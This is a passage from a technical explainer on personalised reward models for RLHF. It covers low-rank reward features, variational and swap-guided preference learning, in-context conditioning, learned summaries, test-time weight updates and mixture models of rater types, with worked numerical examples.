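| Both | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Rater 17 scores the faith reply 2 units above the secular one, and rater 42 scores it 2 units below. Rater 5's column equals half of rater 17's plus one and a half times rater 42's, and this would still hold if we added more replies. With two features, every other rater's rewards are a weighted sum of the rewards of any two raters whose weights aren't multiples of each other. In linear algebra terms, the table of rewards has rank 2, which is why Bose and colleagues call the approach low-rank.

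The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict a person's opinion of a film from a few of their ratings and many of other people's. A table of 1,000 raters and 10,000 responses has 10 million rewards, but with ten features it can be described by 110,000 numbers, ten for each rater and ten for each response. A film recommender can store a list of features for every film, but there are too many possible responses to do the same for each, so the network computes the features from the text.

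Training fits the features and all the rater vectors together. In LoRe, the loss is

$$\sum_u\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{j=1}^{n_u}-\ln\sigma\big(w_u\cdot[\phi(x_j,y_{j+})-\phi(x_j,y_{j-})]\big)$$

where $n_u$ is the number of comparisons by rater $u$. Dividing by $n_u$ gives every rater equal influence, so someone with 200 comparisons counts no more than someone with 20. Nobody has to name the features or explain their choices.

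The developer chooses the number of features, $d$. If $d$ is too small, the model cannot represent some differences in taste. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, and its features may then be of little use for anyone else.

### Fitting a new rater

When a new rater arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only that rater's weights. For each comparison, the network computes the difference in features between the chosen and rejected responses, $\Delta_j$, and the weights minimise

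$$\sum_j -\ln\sigma(w\cdot\Delta_j)$$

This is logistic regression. The loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Suppose a new rater judges nine pairs. In four of them, the replies differ only by one unit of religious language, and the rater picks the more religious reply three times. In the other five, they differ only by one unit of advice, and the rater picks the reply with more advice four times. The loss is lowest where the predicted probabilities match these shares:

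$$\sigma(w_1) = \tfrac{3}{4},\quad w_1 = \ln 3 = 1.10 \qquad\qquad \sigma(w_2) = \tfrac{4}{5},\quad w_2 = \ln 4 = 1.39$$

The model can now predict a choice the rater has never made. The faith reply has one more unit of religious language and one less unit of advice than the secular reply, so the difference in reward is $1.10 - 1.39 = -0.29$, and the rater should choose the faith reply 43% of the time.

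If the rater had picked the more religious reply all four times, the loss would keep falling as $w_1$ grew, and the best weight would be infinite. This often happens when a rater has made only a few comparisons, so developers penalise large weights, restrict their range or stop training early.

The choice of questions also matters, because a tenth pair that differed only in advice would reveal nothing more about this rater's attitude to religion. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore choose the pairs that should reveal most about the weights. In their tests on PRISM and one other dataset, the method predicted preferences 10–15% better than a pooled model, measured by area under the ROC curve, when users had answered fewer than ten questions. A separate reward model for each user did poorly because it could not use other users' data.

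Features that suit the training raters may not suit new ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) retested LoRe and Shenfeld and colleagues' method on simulated PersonalLLM users whose tastes varied widely. Shenfeld and colleagues' method predicted 94.4% of choices correctly for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users. LoRe predicted 89.4% correctly for training users and 88.6% for new ones, while a pooled model reached about 90% for both groups.

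### LoRe's non-negative weights

LoRe restricts each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. A rater's reward is then a weighted average of the features, so if every feature is higher for response A than for response B, the model cannot represent a rater who prefers B.

LoRe does not allow rater 42's weight of $-1$ on religious language, because a rater's weights cannot be negative. If a feature rises with religious language, the lowest weight a rater can give it is zero, which ignores the feature. To represent rater 42's dislike, the model needs another feature that falls as religious language rises.

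In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on 60 synthetic raters, many of whom had opposite tastes. With one feature, LoRe has to give every rater a weight of 1, which makes it a pooled model, and it predicted 50.9% of choices correctly. A version that allowed negative weights, also with one feature, reached 89.0%. With two features, LoRe reached 88.8%, since one could serve as the negative of the other.

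For any fixed group of raters, the developer can in principle make up for the restriction by adding one feature. For example, two features with unrestricted weights describe raters as points on a plane, and three LoRe features can form the corners of a triangle large enough to contain all those points. But a new rater may fall outside the triangle. If the corners are raters 17, 42 and 5, who all like advice, LoRe can never fit a new rater who dislikes it, however many comparisons that person supplies.

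(The high accuracies that Bose and colleagues originally reported for LoRe are unreliable, because the preprocessing code formatted chosen and rejected responses differently.)

### What the features mean

Labels such as "religious language" make the example easier to follow, but a trained model does not provide them, and its features may not correspond to anything so simple. Many different sets of features and weights give exactly the same rewards. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $R$,

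$$\phi^\top w_u = (\phi^\top R)(R^{-1}w_u)$$

so we can replace the features with $R^\top\phi$ and the weights with $R^{-1}w_u$ without changing a single prediction.

For example, we could replace the two features with their sum, $\phi_1+\phi_2$, and their difference, $\phi_1-\phi_2$. The matching weights are $(w_1+w_2)/2$ and $(w_1-w_2)/2$:

| | Religious language | Advice | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
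| Rater 17 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rater 42 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rater 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The faith reply has a sum of 1 and a difference of 1, so the three raters still give it 3, −1 and 0. Raters 42 and 5 have different attitudes to religious language in the original version, but in the new one they have the same weight on the second feature and differ only on the first. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so the data cannot distinguish them.

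Barreto and colleagues say that each feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much a rater values it. This claim is too strong without further constraints because, as Eldagla and colleagues point out, a suitable $R$ can make a single feature appear to match a given concept as closely or as loosely as one likes. LoRe's restriction rules out most choices of $R$, but not always all of them.

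The rewards don't depend on $R$, so a developer can safely say that rater 42 scores the faith reply 2 units below the secular one, or compare two raters' rewards across many responses. To learn what a rater likes, the developer should look at these rewards rather than the individual weights.

### More raters or more comparisons

If a developer can afford 6,000 comparisons, a bound derived by Barreto and colleagues favours collecting ten from each of 600 raters over 100 from each of 60.

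Let $m$ be the number of raters, drawn at random from the population, and $n$ the number of comparisons by each. The bound limits the gap between a model's average loss on this data, $L_S$, and its average loss over the whole population, $L_D$. With the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$|L_D - L_S| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

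$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies across comparisons by the same rater, averaged over raters. $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies across raters. Collecting more comparisons per rater shrinks only the within-rater term, so if the model happens to suit the 60 raters unusually well, asking them more questions will not reveal this.

Suppose $V_{\text{within}}$ is 0.04, $V_{\text{between}}$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05. These are made-up values, but they show how the bound behaves:

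| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 60 | Unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 0.008 |

Collecting unlimited comparisons from the same 60 people, instead of 100 from each, barely lowers the bound. Using ten times as many raters cuts it by three-quarters with the same total number of comparisons.

The formula applies to a model chosen in advance. Training instead picks the model that fits the data best, which makes overfitting possible, so Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound that also grows with the variety of models training could have produced. The second bound depends on $m$ and $n$ in the same way as the first.

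For a fixed total number of comparisons, both bounds are lowest with one comparison per rater. Taken literally, this would make the tags useless, because a tag that appears only once does not link its comparison to any other, so the data is no more informative than anonymous data. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that each rater also supplies separate comparisons for fitting their weights, which are not counted in the total. In practice, it makes sense to collect enough comparisons to fit each rater's weights and to get the rest from additional raters. PRISM, with its many participants and few comparisons from each, is closer to this than the Reddit TL;DR experiment with ten raters.

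### Thirteen synthetic features

Barreto and colleagues created many synthetic raters with known tastes to test how well a reward-feature model adapts to new raters. They defined 13 features that a program can compute from the text, including length, average word length, and the shares of vowels, punctuation, alliteration, adverbs and words repeated from the prompt. Each synthetic rater likes or dislikes each feature, which allows $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ different raters. A rater always chooses the response with the higher total score.

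Most experiments used 60 training raters, who liked each feature with probability 0.7. The researchers trained Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, to output 32 features of its own, without showing it the original 13. They then fitted weights for 500 new raters and tested the predictions on unseen comparisons.

| Comparisons from each new rater | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
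| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled model, which needs no comparisons from the new rater, reached 62.6% accuracy, so ignoring the rater's identity worked better when five or fewer comparisons were available. With ten comparisons, conditioning on the rater gave a clear gain, and most of the improvement had come by 30. Accuracy also rose when the researchers trained on more raters, which is consistent with the bound.

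Barreto and colleagues also fitted a new final layer for each rater on top of the pooled model's features. With ten comparisons this reached only 62.9%, and they conclude that a model trained without tags does not learn the features that distinguish raters. The test isn't quite fair, because ten comparisons are very few for fitting a weight to each of the pooled model's 1,024 features. The information may have been there but too hard to extract.

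Another alternative, which required no training, was to put ten of the rater's past choices in a language model's prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o then predicted the rater's next choice about as accurately as guessing would. Barreto and colleagues suggest that both models based their predictions on their own judgments of response quality instead of the examples. Those judgments have little to do with vowels or adverbs. In a follow-up where the simulated rater always preferred the more helpful response, Gemini was right 63% of the time without examples and 62% with them.

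This is weak evidence against prompting. The instructions were to judge impartially and "be as objective as possible", without any mention that the examples came from the person whose choice the model had to predict. Much stronger language models have also appeared since. A fair test would be to ask one of them directly to imitate the rater.

The researchers also tested whether the fitted rewards could improve the responses a rater receives. They generated 40 responses to each prompt, then used the pooled model to select one and the reward-feature model, fitted on 30 comparisons, to select another. The synthetic raters preferred the reward-feature model's selection more often, and its advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from.

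Like other synthetic raters, these never make mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that low-rank rewards can separate tastes and transfer them to new raters, but it doesn't test whether they can separate taste from error.

### Reward models as raters

The synthetic tastes were also built as weighted sums of features, as the model assumes. To test the model on preferences that weren't built to fit this assumption, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as raters, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM. They held out each rater in turn, trained on the others, and fitted the held-out rater from 50 comparisons. In most cases the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the pooled model.

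The test excluded every pair on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority. The remaining pairs were those where rater identity matters most, so the gains would probably be smaller on unfiltered data.

Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with real people, because each of these reward models averages over many raters and so hides some of the differences between those raters. But people are less consistent than reward models. If a rater gives their usual answer only 80% of the time, as in the earlier calculation from repeated judgements, about two of their ten comparisons will be misleading, and ten may no longer be enough.

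## Inferring a rater's preferences from a few choices

A reward-feature model needs a new round of optimisation for each new rater. A network can instead learn to infer the rater's preferences from a few of their past choices. This treats the preferences as a latent variable, a quantity that isn't observed directly. Researchers have represented them as a vector, a written summary or a change to the model's weights. Some of the resulting models fit their training data better without learning much about what the rater prefers.

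### Variational preference learning

In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues train two networks together, an encoder that reads a rater's choices and a decoder that scores responses. Suppose rater 17 has compared four pairs of replies. The model scores the faith reply for rater 17 as follows:

1. A language model turns each reply, together with its prompt, into a vector.
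2. The encoder combines the chosen and rejected vectors from each comparison, then merges the four results. It outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each coordinate of a latent vector $z$, which together define a normal distribution.
3. The model draws $z$ from that distribution.
4. The decoder takes $z$ and the vector for the faith reply, and outputs the score $r(x,y,z)$.

Training only requires a record of which comparisons came from the same person. If $C_u$ is the set of past comparisons by rater $u$ and $q(z \mid C_u)$ is the encoder's distribution, the loss on another comparison by that rater is

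$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_u)}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_+,z)-r(x,y_-,z)\big)\Big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over draws of $z$. It falls when $z$ contains information that helps the decoder predict the rater's choices.

The second term is a penalty for moving the distribution away from a standard normal, which is the same for every rater. For one coordinate, the penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is

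$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2\right)$$

This is zero when $\mu=0$ and $s=1$, and 1.44 when $\mu=1.5$ and $s=0.5$. Without the penalty, the encoder could map each training rater to its own isolated point. The latent vector would then do little more than identify the rater, and the encoder might map a new rater to a point far from any the decoder was trained on.

The first language experiments, in 2024, used GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. One dataset, Pets, had two simulated raters who agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed about the other two.

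| Data | Language model | Pooled | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| UF-P-2 | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |

The researchers also flipped some of the labels in the raters' past comparisons at test time. The variational model still did better than earlier methods when 25% of the labels were flipped, but it only matched the pooled model when 50% were flipped, which leaves no information in the labels. This suggests that the model was using the labels.

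Poddar and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots. In a maze where raters wanted the robot to reach different places, the pooled reward averaged their goals and sent the robot to the wrong place. The variational model's rewards had very different scales for different values of $z$, so the researchers replaced each reward with the outcome's Borda count for the individual rater, which always lies between 0 and 1.

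Having a distribution over $z$ lets the model choose questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most. In the robot experiments, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

### Posterior collapse

The decoder can also learn to ignore $z$, a problem already known from other variational models as posterior collapse. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that this often happens in variational preference learning.

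Early in training, the encoder has not learned to extract anything useful, so $z$ is mostly noise. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, and can reduce its loss by using those alone. Once the decoder ignores $z$, the first term of the loss no longer depends on the encoder, so only the penalty trains it. The encoder can bring the penalty to zero by outputting $\mu=0$ and $s=1$ for every rater. This makes $z$ pure noise, so the decoder continues to ignore it, and the result is a pooled model.

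Kim and Kim detected collapse by counting active units, the coordinates of $z$ whose mean varies noticeably between raters. On UF-P-4, the variational model had no active units with either of two Llama models at any of three values of $\beta$. On UF-P-2, it collapsed at the smallest value, $3\times10^{-7}$, but not at $3\times10^{-6}$, so reducing the penalty does not reliably prevent collapse.

Active units don't guarantee that $z$ is useful. With Llama-3.1-8B and $\beta=3\times10^{-6}$, 91% of units were active on UF-P-2, but accuracy was 62.7%, against 62.6% for the pooled model.

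A more informative test is to swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a rater's comparisons, which creates an imaginary rater with opposite tastes. On Pets, a collapsed encoder gave both raters the same mean and variance, while an encoder that had not collapsed gave them roughly opposite means and similar variances. This makes sense if the mean represents what the rater likes and the variance represents how much the comparisons reveal about those tastes.

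Kim and Kim used this pattern to design a method called swap-guided preference learning, which makes three changes. The first adds a loss that pushes the encoder towards the mirrored pattern:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big)+\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the vector of log-variances, $\cos$ measures whether two vectors point the same way, and $\eta$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. The loss is zero when the means point in opposite directions and the log-variances in the same direction.

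The second change lets the distribution of $z$ take shapes other than a normal curve. The model draws $z$ from the normal distribution and then repeatedly shifts and rescales it, using an extra encoder output $c$. To keep the effect of a swap separate, it splits $c$ into two parts:

$$c_d=\tfrac{1}{2}(c-c_{\text{swap}}),\qquad c_s=\tfrac{1}{2}(c+c_{\text{swap}})$$

If one coordinate of $c$ is 5 and becomes 1 after a swap, then $c_d=2$ and $c_s=3$. Swapping changes $c_d$ to $-2$ and leaves $c_s$ at 3. The model uses $c_d$ only for the shifts and $c_s$ only for the rescaling.

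Third, the decoder now uses $z$ to adjust the vector for each response. The adjustment is larger when $z$ carries a strong signal about the rater and smaller when the signal is uncertain.

| Method (Llama-3.1-8B) | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.7% | 62.6% | 57.4% |
| Variational | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.1% |
| Swap-guided | 100% | 63.7% | 62.2% |

The swap-guided model did not collapse in any of the UF-P settings tested, and training took only slightly longer. Its gain was substantial on UF-P-4 but only about one point on UF-P-2.

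The pooled model's 62.6% on UF-P-2 is surprising because the two raters in that dataset always disagree. If they judge the same pairs, a pooled model must score 50%. Kim and Kim's test set must differ from this setup in some way, so its scores aren't comparable with those from other versions of UF-P-2.

The added loss also applies only to the encoder, so the encoder could produce perfectly mirrored means that the decoder ignores. Kim and Kim checked for this by replacing $z$ with random noise, which made the swap-guided model's predictions worse but barely changed the collapsed model's.

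### Past choices in the prompt

In-context conditioning uses a rater's past comparisons directly, so it needs no latent vector. The developer puts the comparisons in the reward model's prompt, marks each response as chosen or rejected, and trains the model to score a new response for the same rater. The reward model trains on thousands of such prompts, whereas Barreto and colleagues had put examples in the prompts of chatbots that had no training for the task.

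Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether these models use the labels by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" on some of the past comparisons and leaving the text unchanged. They kept a swapped history only if every simulated rater who fitted it would make the opposite choice on the new pair, so a model that had inferred the preferences should have reversed its prediction.

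Across three datasets and two small language models, 85.95% of initially correct predictions stayed the same. On UF-P-2, the model trained from Qwen2.5-0.5B changed only 6.83% of its initially correct predictions.

The models did use their prompts. Adding past comparisons raised the Qwen model's training accuracy on UF-P-2 from 48.44% to 97.06%, but accuracy on test pairs was only 53.33%. The model had learned patterns in the prompt that predicted the training labels but helped little on other pairs.

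Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts such as which questions the rater had answered. This is plausible because nearly every training example had its own combination of questions. Each history contained four comparisons from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations, and there were only 7,516 training examples. The model could therefore memorise which answer went with which combination, but the combinations at test time were new.

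This may also explain why Poddar and colleagues found it essential, when training the variational method on larger datasets, to repeat each comparison with four or eight different histories from the same rater. The repetition makes it harder to memorise the answer from any one history.

With real raters, shortcuts may work on test data too. Suppose rater 17's past prompts all concern church life, but they chose the less religious reply every time. A model that relies on the topic would predict that they prefer the more religious reply. If most people who ask about church life like religious replies, this shortcut would improve average accuracy but mispredict rater 17's choices.

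Explicitly telling the model to pay attention to the labels did not help consistently. On UF-P-2, the share of predictions that changed rose from 6.83% to 8.98%, but on UF-P-4 it fell from 20.82% to 8.17%. Much larger models might follow the labels better, since these had only about 0.5 or 1 billion parameters.

### Written summaries

A written summary can leave out details that a reward model might otherwise use as shortcuts. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) introduce PLUS, a method that trains a language model to summarise a rater's history and a reward model to score responses given that summary.

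The reward model trains with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The summariser trains by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the log-probability that the reward model assigns to the rater's actual choice on a new pair:

$$\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_+,\text{summary})-r(x,y_-,\text{summary})\big)$$

Training alternates between the two. Training the summariser matters because an untrained one often picks out the wrong details. For one cat lover in the Pets data, the untrained summariser wrote that the user preferred short, factual information, while the trained one wrote that the user was interested in cats and not dogs.

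On UF-P-2, PLUS predicted 69.40% of choices correctly, compared with 58.12% for the pooled model and 59.62% for in-context conditioning. A reward model given a written statement of the rater's true preference reached 69.10%, so PLUS's summaries seem to have captured nearly everything useful. With summaries from GPT-4o, which was not trained for this task, accuracy was only 59.30%, even with a larger reward model.

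Nam and colleagues also trained models on raters who preferred cats or dogs and tested them on raters who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS reached 93.67% and in-context conditioning 72.50%, although both had been nearly perfect on cats and dogs. The larger drop for in-context conditioning fits the explanation that in-context models overfit to particular content. On PRISM, PLUS did only slightly better than the pooled model, with 62.9% against 59.8%.

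A rater can read a summary and correct it, which is an advantage over a list of numbers. But training rewards the summariser only for improving predictions, so the reward model may not use the words as a human reader would. Developers can test this by editing the summary to state the opposite preference and checking whether the scores reverse.

### Putting the labels into the weights

Wang and colleagues' own solution, preference-aligned test-time training, uses each past comparison to change some of the reward model's weights. For each comparison, the network computes an activation vector for the chosen response, $k_+$, and one for the rejected response, $k_-$. It then updates a weight matrix $W$:

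$$W\leftarrow W+\eta\,v\,(k_+-k_-)^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $v$ is a vector derived from the weights of the final layer, which turns activations into scores. The model scores new responses for this rater using the updated matrix, and the past comparisons no longer need to be in the prompt.

In a simplified network with one layer, the score of a new response with activation vector $k$ changes by

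$$a\sum_i (k_{i+}-k_{i-})\cdot k$$

where $a$ is a constant. If $a$ is positive, the score rises when the response resembles those the rater chose and falls when it resembles those the rater rejected.

Suppose the activations record only religious language and advice, and $a=0.5$. In two past comparisons the rater chose the reply with one more unit of religious language, and in a third chose the reply with one less unit of advice. The differences add up to $(2,-1)$. The faith reply, $(1,0)$, gains 1 point and the secular reply, $(0,1)$, loses 0.5, so the gap between their scores shifts by 1.5 in favour of the faith reply.

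Swapping every label would move the model's preference by 1.5 points in the other direction. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the simplified network, swapping the labels always produces an equal and opposite shift. The predicted choice may stay the same, though. If the model favoured the faith reply by 2 points before any update, it would still favour it by 0.5 after learning from the swapped labels. In Wang and colleagues' reversal test, 77.81% of initially correct predictions changed, compared with 14.05% for in-context conditioning.

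This update closely resembles the logistic regression that fits a new rater's weights in a low-rank reward. If those weights start at zero, the first gradient step sets them to a multiple of the same sum of differences.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train a reward model so that a single gradient step adapts it well to a rater. Their method, meta reward modelling, gives each rater a weighted combination of shared reward functions. During training, it splits a rater's comparisons into two sets and takes one gradient step on the first set, from starting weights common to all raters. It then measures the loss on the second set and adjusts the starting weights and the shared functions to reduce that loss.

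The method also gives more influence to raters whose choices remain hard to predict after the step. This helps people with unusual tastes, but careless raters are hard to predict too, and the loss can't distinguish the two groups.

On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 training comparisons per rater, the pooled model reached 67.8% and the best earlier method 68.3%. Meta reward modelling reached 69.6%, but it used response embeddings from a newer model than most of the methods it was compared with. With the older embeddings it reached 68.8%. Cai and colleagues also found that most of the earlier methods barely improved on the pooled model, if at all.

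Wang and colleagues compared all these methods using Qwen2.5-0.5B and four past comparisons per test pair:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 49.88% | 58.35% | 48.83% |
| Variational | 50.16% | 57.73% | 50.07% |
| Swap-guided | 52.68% | 58.80% | 50.18% |
| PLUS | 51.76% | 58.86% | 50.65% |
| In-context | 53.33% | 60.46% | 51.05% |
| Meta reward modelling | 69.55% | 59.40% | 58.23% |
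| Test-time weight update | 75.40% | 64.00% | 61.27% |

The two methods that do much better than pooling on UF-P-2 both take a gradient step on the rater's choices. The label sets the direction of that step, so the model cannot easily use a comparison's text while ignoring which response won.

The low scores for the variational model and PLUS conflict with the results originally reported for both methods. The test sets differed, and four comparisons may be too few for some methods. Nam and colleagues also warn that PLUS can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. The table is good evidence that these methods are fragile, but not that they cannot work.

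### Strength and uncertainty

Even when a model uses the labels, it may misjudge how strong a preference is. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) analyse a one-layer network that averages the feature differences in past comparisons, signed according to the rater's choice. Suppose each comparison differs by one unit of a single feature, and the rater's weight on it is $\theta$. The average signed difference is then $\tanh(\theta/2)$, so increasing the weight from 1 to 4 only about doubles the average, from 0.46 to 0.96.

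The network then applies a fixed linear map to this average, and no linear map can undo the distortion for every rater. If a rater's true weights on two features are 4 and 1, the network may treat them as roughly 2 and 1. It would then wrongly reject a response that gains one unit of the first feature and loses three of the second. The simplified weight update above also adds up signed differences, so it should have the same limitation.

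Sun and colleagues conclude that in-context adaptation from binary choices is impossible even for expressive networks. Their proof covers only the one-layer network, so it does not support this conclusion. With enough varied comparisons, logistic regression can recover the weights from binary choices alone.

Their solution is to add the time each choice took, because people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average signed choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the reward difference. Adding response times raised the one-layer network's accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% for simulated raters unlike those in training, but lowered it from 93.6% to 87.8% for raters like those in training.

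A few comparisons may also leave a rater's preference unclear. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, combines a variational encoder with a low-rank reward. The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution over the rater's tastes, and the model combines these distributions, giving more weight to those with lower variance. For example, if one comparison gives a mean of 2 with variance 1 and another gives a mean of $-1$ with variance 4, the combined distribution has mean 1.4 and variance 0.8.

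The model compares this distribution with several learned distributions, each of which has its own reward function. The closer the rater is to one of them, the more weight its reward function gets. If the weighted reward functions give a mean difference of $m$ between two responses, with variance $V$, the predicted probability is approximately

$$\sigma\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi V/8}}\right)$$

Suppose two reward functions have equal weight, and one scores the faith reply 3 points higher while the other scores the secular reply 1 point higher. Then $m=1$ and $V=4$, so the model predicts a 65% chance that the rater will choose the faith reply. Ignoring the variance would give 73%.

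One weakness is that the variance of the rater's distribution falls with every added comparison, even if the comparisons contradict each other. Contradictory choices may instead place the rater's mean between the learned distributions. This spreads the weight over several reward functions, which makes predictions more cautious when those functions disagree.

On the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, the method reached 95.3%, compared with 90.4% for the pooled model and 86.6% for the original variational method. On PRISM the scores were closer, with the new method at 61.8% and the pooled model at 60.1%. Lee and colleagues also found that the new method's predicted probabilities on PRISM were more reliable, as the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

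### Reversing the labels as a check

A model can become more accurate without learning a rater's preferences. It can use the topics the rater asks about, or the new training method can produce better scores for everyone, as may have happened with Li and colleagues' rater vectors.

Developers should report a label-reversal test alongside accuracy, which requires no new data. They score each held-out pair of responses twice, once with the rater's real history and once with the chosen and rejected labels in that history swapped, and measure how much the difference between the two responses' scores changes. If it hardly changes, the model is not using the rater's choices, however accurate it is.

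The test is harder to interpret with real raters than with simulated ones, because nobody knows what a real person's opposite would choose. The prediction should change mainly on pairs that divide raters, such as the faith and secular replies, so a 100% reversal rate would not be a good target. If one reply to the grieving user is kind and the other is garbled, a good model should prefer the kind one with either history, since this judgement belongs in the shared component. Developers should therefore report results separately for pairs that divide raters and pairs they agree on.

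## Mixtures over types of rater

A latent vector can place each rater anywhere in a continuous space. A mixture model makes a stronger assumption, that every rater belongs to one of a few types and that all raters of one type share a reward function. The model learns the types and their members from the data, without labels. If the assumption is roughly right, a rater who has made only a few comparisons benefits from the data of everyone else of the same type.

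### Fitting the types

Suppose there are $K$ types. Type $k$ has reward $r_k$ and makes up a share $\pi_k$ of raters. The probability that a rater of type $k$ would make all of rater $u$'s choices is

$$P_k(u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n_u} \sigma\big(r_k(x_j,y_{j+}) - r_k(x_j,y_{j-})\big)$$

Rater $u$'s type is unknown, so the model averages over types:

$$P(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,P_k(u)$$

Training looks for the shares and rewards that make everyone's choices most probable. The standard method is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which repeats two steps:

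1. Using the current rewards, compute the probability that each rater belongs to each type, $q_{uk} = \pi_k P_k(u) \,/\, \sum_l \pi_l P_l(u)$.
2. Refit each type's reward on all the comparisons, giving rater $u$'s comparisons the weight $q_{uk}$, and set $\pi_k$ to the average of $q_{uk}$ over raters.

For example, suppose one reply in every comparison is more religious than the other. The current model has two equally common types, a religious type that chooses the more religious reply with probability 0.9 and a secular type that chooses it with probability 0.1. A rater chooses the more religious reply in two of three comparisons. The religious type would produce those choices with probability $0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.081$ and the secular type with probability $0.1^2 \times 0.9 = 0.009$, so the rater belongs to the religious type with probability $0.081/0.090 = 0.9$.

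If the data contains four raters, who chose the more religious reply three times, twice, once and never, their probabilities of belonging to the religious type are 0.999, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001. The refit sets the religious type's new probability to the weighted share of religious choices:

$$\frac{0.999 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 0}{3 \times (0.999 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.001)} = 0.82$$

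The secular type's probability becomes 0.18. After more rounds, the two types' probabilities settle at 0.79 and 0.21. The model then predicts that two choices by the same rater will match two-thirds of the time, as they do in the data.

Each round makes the observed choices at least as probable as before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best. If both types start with the same reward, every rater fits both equally well, refitting gives both types the same new reward, and the types never separate. Developers therefore start the types with slightly different parameters.

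Refitting a large network in every round takes a lot of compute, so many developers use gradient descent on $-\ln P(u)$ instead. Each type's parameters still receive rater $u$'s gradient multiplied by the same weight $q_{uk}$. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes methods that use EM-style steps to infer types and train a separate policy for each, without a reward model.

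Three comparisons were enough in the example because the two types were so different. If the religious type chose the more religious reply with probability 0.6 and the other type with probability 0.4, a rater who chose it in two of three comparisons would have only a 0.6 probability of being the religious type. Reaching 0.9 would take six more religious choices than secular ones. A typical rater of the religious type would need about 30 comparisons to produce that margin, and the median PRISM participant supplied 19.

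### Why comparisons need to be linked

The product in $P_k(u)$ requires a record of which comparisons came from the same rater. Shirali and colleagues' correction for pooled models also relied on linking comparisons by the same rater. An even mix of the 0.9 and 0.1 types chooses reply A half the time, as does an indifferent population. The two populations differ in how often one rater chooses A twice, which has probability $\tfrac12(0.9^2 + 0.1^2) = 0.41$ in the mixed population and 0.25 in the indifferent one.

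Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a measure of lasting disagreement, which they call $\tau$. They score a choice of A as $+1$ and a choice of B as $-1$, and define $\tau$ as the variance between raters in their average score on the pair. They prove that

$$\tau = 2\,\big(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}\big)$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one rater, asked twice, gives different answers. In the mixed population these are 0.50 and $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, so $\tau = 0.64$. In the indifferent population both are 0.50 and $\tau$ is zero.

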